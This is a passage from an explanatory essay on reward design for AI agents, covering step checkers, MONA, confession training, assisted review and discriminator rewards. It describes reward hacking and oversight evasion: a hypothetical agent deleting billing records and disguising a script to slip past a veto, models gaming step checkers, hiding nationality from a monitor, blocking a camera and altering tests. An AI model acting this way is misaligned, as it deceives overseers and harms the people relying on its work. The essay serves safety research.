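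Few researchers now pay people to label steps at scale. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 compare right and wrong solutions to each problem and write a checklist from the differences. During training, a smaller model matched each checklist item to a step and scored it. The team standardised the step scores and the outcome reward separately before adding them, much as Girgis and colleagues did with rewards and constraints.

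A model trained with checklist scores for each step averaged 72.5% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.3% for a strong method that used outcomes alone. Training with a single checklist score for the whole solution gave 69.0%, and the model learned to raise its score by repeatedly correcting itself. It got stuck in these loops in 48.1% of attempts at one competition's problems, compared with 26.5% with step scores. Xie and colleagues also report that every correct answer from their model on that competition rested on entirely correct reasoning, but they tested only one attempt at each of 30 problems.

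A step checker can fail badly when used without an outcome reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on hard competition problems using only a step checker's scores. With one checker, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never got above 4%. When they rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in score disappeared, which means much of what the model had learned was style.

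With another checker, the score reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The checker looked for wrong steps, and an answer with no mathematics contains no wrong steps. This is the inaction trap again, though here nobody had set a penalty. A model with 1.5 billion parameters probably had little chance of solving these problems anyway, so the low accuracy is less informative than the high scores.

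*VeriGate* (2026) treats the main problem as how to add step scores without making the verifier less reliable. One solution is to keep the step checker out of the reward and use it only to choose which rollouts to train on, as Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) did in *Beyond Correctness*. They kept correct answers with well-supported steps and wrong answers with poorly supported ones, and both accuracy and reasoning improved. The policy may still drift towards whatever the checker wrongly approves, as with other filters on training data.

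### Why a good step can still be harmful

The step checkers that need the least labelling learn from outcomes. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a solution, label each step as right or wrong, and predict whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended only on whether that prediction was right. Because spotting a bad step helps to predict a bad answer, the model learned to label steps without being trained on step labels. A model with 4 billion parameters did well on a benchmark of reasoning errors after training on 3,200 solutions.

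A checker that learns from test results would probably not catch the billing agent's deletion. Deleting the forty records makes the tests pass, so the checker would likely learn to label the deletion a good step. It could catch a faulty date calculation, but like the verifier, it would miss harm that doesn't make the tests fail. To catch the deletion, someone has to define the harm separately from success, as Li and Shi did with rules for individual commands.

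### Rewarding only what a reviewer can foresee

Harm can also be spread over several steps. Suppose the billing agent first names a script "clean up temporary files" and later uses it to delete the records. The name achieves nothing by itself, but it helps the deletion escape a veto. When the tests pass, ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces the naming along with the agent's other steps.

A group at Google DeepMind proposed cutting that link. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training judges the action at step i by all the rewards that follow it, up to the last step T:

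rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

Under MONA, the action counts only for its immediate reward and the reviewer's approval, aᵢ:

rᵢ + aᵢ

The reviewer bases approval on a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what happens next. Naming the script misleadingly would therefore get no extra reward unless the reviewer thought the name was useful. The agent can still learn long plans, because a reviewer can approve a sensible first step towards a distant goal. People often judge plans before seeing the results. Ought gives the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

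Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later rewards. It might still try to impress the reviewer with its current action, but it gains nothing from preparing a deception for later.

MONA loses one advantage of a veto, which is that reviewers only have to recognise harm. Under MONA, they also have to judge which harmless actions are useful.

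### Tests, loans and boxes

The researchers tried MONA in three small environments, using the same rewards for MONA and ordinary training so that only the planning horizon differed.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the task. Ordinary training taught Gemini to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so a trivial program could pass them and earn a high measured reward despite being bad. The MONA model had a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on proper held-out tests.

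In the loan environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan after reading only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In this artificial data, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time, so a model could earn more reward by using nationality. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten application. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same finances with more doubt when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". The monitor caught almost none of this. The MONA model made decisions about as good as cash flow and the other permitted facts allow, and changing the nationality didn't affect them.

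But the monitor may have had little to do with the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid nationality. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it before training. The experiment shows that outcome rewards can produce a hidden code, but it is weaker evidence that a penalty causes a model to invent one.

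In the last environment, a simple grid, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. With less accurate approval, the MONA agent needed a longer planning horizon to complete the task, but the researchers still found a horizon at which it did so without blocking the camera.

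### What short-sighted training gives up

In the programming and loan environments, MONA removed only reward that the agent should not have earned. In general, it also makes agents miss good strategies that no reviewer would foresee, and finding such strategies was the main reason to reward outcomes. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played a famous move that experts first took for a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues say such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

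MONA also doesn't address violations that take a single step. In the programming environment, the agent could still write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the reviewer to judge, and the reviewer has to judge it well. A plain command to delete the records is one step, so the veto would have to catch it.

The approval also must not depend on results. When the researchers had a frozen model finish each loan decision and used the resulting score as the approval, the trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone. Many automatic methods for scoring steps rely on this kind of trial run.

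In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to watch existing systems more closely for reward hacking instead of using MONA on them. They expected MONA to become necessary once agents could follow plans that people can't detect. That advice looks more doubtful after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents spent days preparing forged records. Nobody knows whether MONA would have prevented this, because the experiments with language models had only two steps.

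### Rewarding admissions

An agent often has information about its own conduct that no reviewer has, but it normally loses the reward if it admits a violation. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) asked the model, after it gave its answer, for a separate report on whether it had followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the original answer.

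In the billing example, the agent that deleted the records would keep its reward for passing the tests and could earn more by admitting the deletion. The method therefore doesn't discourage the deletion, but an admission would show the developer where to look.

The researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to write such reports and tested it in unfamiliar situations involving made-up facts, ignored instructions, scheming and reward hacking. When the model lied or left out a failing in its main answer, it often admitted this in the report. Training made the reports only modestly more honest, which suggests that much of the honesty was there before training.

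A grader still has to judge whether the report is honest, and a false report that fools the grader earns the full reward. The method assumes that telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent lie. This seems most plausible for flagrant violations, where the record would contradict a denial. A model also can't confess to something it doesn't regard as wrong, a problem AISI encountered when it asked models about their own cheating.

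Developers will be tempted to turn admissions into vetoes, and this would undo the separation. Suppose an honest report earns c, the grader catches a false one with probability d, and an admission cancels a task reward of 1. An agent that cheats and confesses earns c. One that cheats and denies it earns 1 + (1 − d)c on average. Confessing pays only when:

c × d > 1

If the grader catches half of false denials, the reward for honesty has to be more than twice the reward for the task. An agent might then earn more by committing violations just to confess them, unless honestly reporting no violations earns as much. Developers can avoid this problem by using confessions only for monitoring. They can investigate what an agent admits and fix the environment that allowed it, without taking the reward away.

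### Reading the whole path with an AI assistant

People can't read the full records of thousands of long rollouts, but an AI assistant can. It can flag suspicious actions and explain why it flagged them, leaving the decision to a person. Uesato and colleagues suggested in 2022 that process feedback would need this kind of help to stay competitive on difficult work.

How much an AI assistant helps people catch violations is uncertain. No study from 2026 appears to have measured how many violations people catch in long agent records with and without one. Zhong and colleagues measured only language models working alone. Anthropic's backlog of alerts and the Hugging Face investigation show that people and AI assistants can each overlook real problems, but they don't show how often the two miss problems when working together.

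An assistant could also make people less careful. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 40% of violations. An assistant flags 60% of them, and the reviewer confirms 90% of those correct flags. If the reviewer reads the remaining records as carefully as before, they catch 70% of violations in total. If they trust the assistant and read only the flagged records, they catch 54%, and they never find the kinds of violation that the assistant always misses.

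A useful experiment would give people with and without help the same records and equal time, and would include both naturally occurring and planted violations. It would need to report results for each kind of violation and count false alarms.

The assistant would also have to be rewarded for exposing violations. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a reviewer in the loan task who consults a prediction market. Traders could notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score without telling the reviewer why. An assistant trained to predict whether work will succeed could do the same. To train one to expose violations instead, a developer would already have to know about some.

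### Learning what human work looks like

Another way to supplement an outcome reward is to show the system examples of good work. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), Damani, Puri and colleagues trained a second model, called a discriminator, to tell the policy's outputs from demonstrations. The policy's reward is:

R = O × D

D is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the output came from the demonstrations. The reward has the form of a gate, O(1 − V), but uses a graded judgement of resemblance instead of a veto, so nobody has to write down what makes an output unacceptable.

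Most of the results concern style. On a program-repair task, the method raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping repairs as small as human ones. Training on outcomes alone also raised accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite the program from scratch. In story writing, the method kept more of the variety of human stories, whereas more than half of the stories from the model trained only on a judge's preferences had an ominous tone.

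One experiment does measure cheating, using arithmetic puzzles like those in Ward and colleagues' experiment, which a model could pass by changing the tests. A model trained on outcomes alone cheated almost every time. Adding a drift penalty didn't prevent this, although the strongest penalty tried was 0.01, a tenth of the one in the earlier worked example. With the discriminator, the model cheated about 1% of the time, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

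The discriminator keeps learning during training, which gives it an advantage over a fixed reviewer. If a fraction ρ of the demonstrations and a fraction π of the policy's accepted outputs have some feature, an ideal discriminator that looks only at that feature gives such outputs a score of:

D = ρ / (ρ + π)

About 10% of the demonstrations in this experiment contained cheating. If the policy also cheated in 10% of its outputs, a cheat would score 0.5. If it cheated in half of them, a cheat would score 0.17 and an honest answer would score 0.64. Cheating therefore earns less reward as it becomes more common. Damani and colleagues saw something like this: cheating rose briefly early in training, but the rise soon reversed.

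This is encouraging for harms that spread, but the cheating was easier to catch because it was visible in the files that the discriminator read. If the discriminator had read only the billing agent's repaired program and final report, a false report in a natural human style could have scored well. The demonstrations in the cheating test also came from OpenAI's o4-mini model rather than from people. So the paper provides good evidence about style, some evidence about tampering with tests, and none about harm to third parties or exceeding authority.

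### How the five changes compare

| Change | Must the reviewer understand the work? | Does it limit ability to what the reviewer can foresee? | Tests on agents with long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step feedback | Yes, each step, unless a model does the checking | Partly, and less when an outcome reward remains | Mainly mathematics and short programs |
| MONA | Yes, well enough to forecast what each action will lead to | Yes | Two steps for language models, more only in a grid game |
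| Confessions | Less, but someone has to check the admissions | No | Cheating and scheming tests, not work lasting days |
| Assisted review | Less than unaided review | No, if the reviewer only vetoes | Used to investigate long records, with no measured comparison |
| Human demonstrations | No, but someone must be able to do the task well | Partly, because unfamiliar methods score lower | None |

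Designs that do better in the second column usually do worse in the third, and vice versa. MONA gives the strongest reason to expect that an agent won't learn a harmful plan nobody noticed, because it doesn't reward any plan the reviewer wouldn't have endorsed. Confessions and assisted review let the agent find better methods, but a concealed violation is still rewarded unless someone discovers it.

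A developer could vary the design with the stakes. On the sealed copy of the billing system, the agent could learn from test results, while an assistant reads its command log and a separate report on what it did. For irreversible actions, such as changes to the live database, it could learn only from a reviewer's approval of each action. This would make the agent somewhat less capable where mistakes do the most damage, but wouldn't affect the rest of its training. The combination is untested, and the hardest part may be deciding how much work counts as one step. An agent working for a week might issue thousands of commands, too many for people to approve one by one, but a whole day's work is too large a step for anyone to predict its effects.
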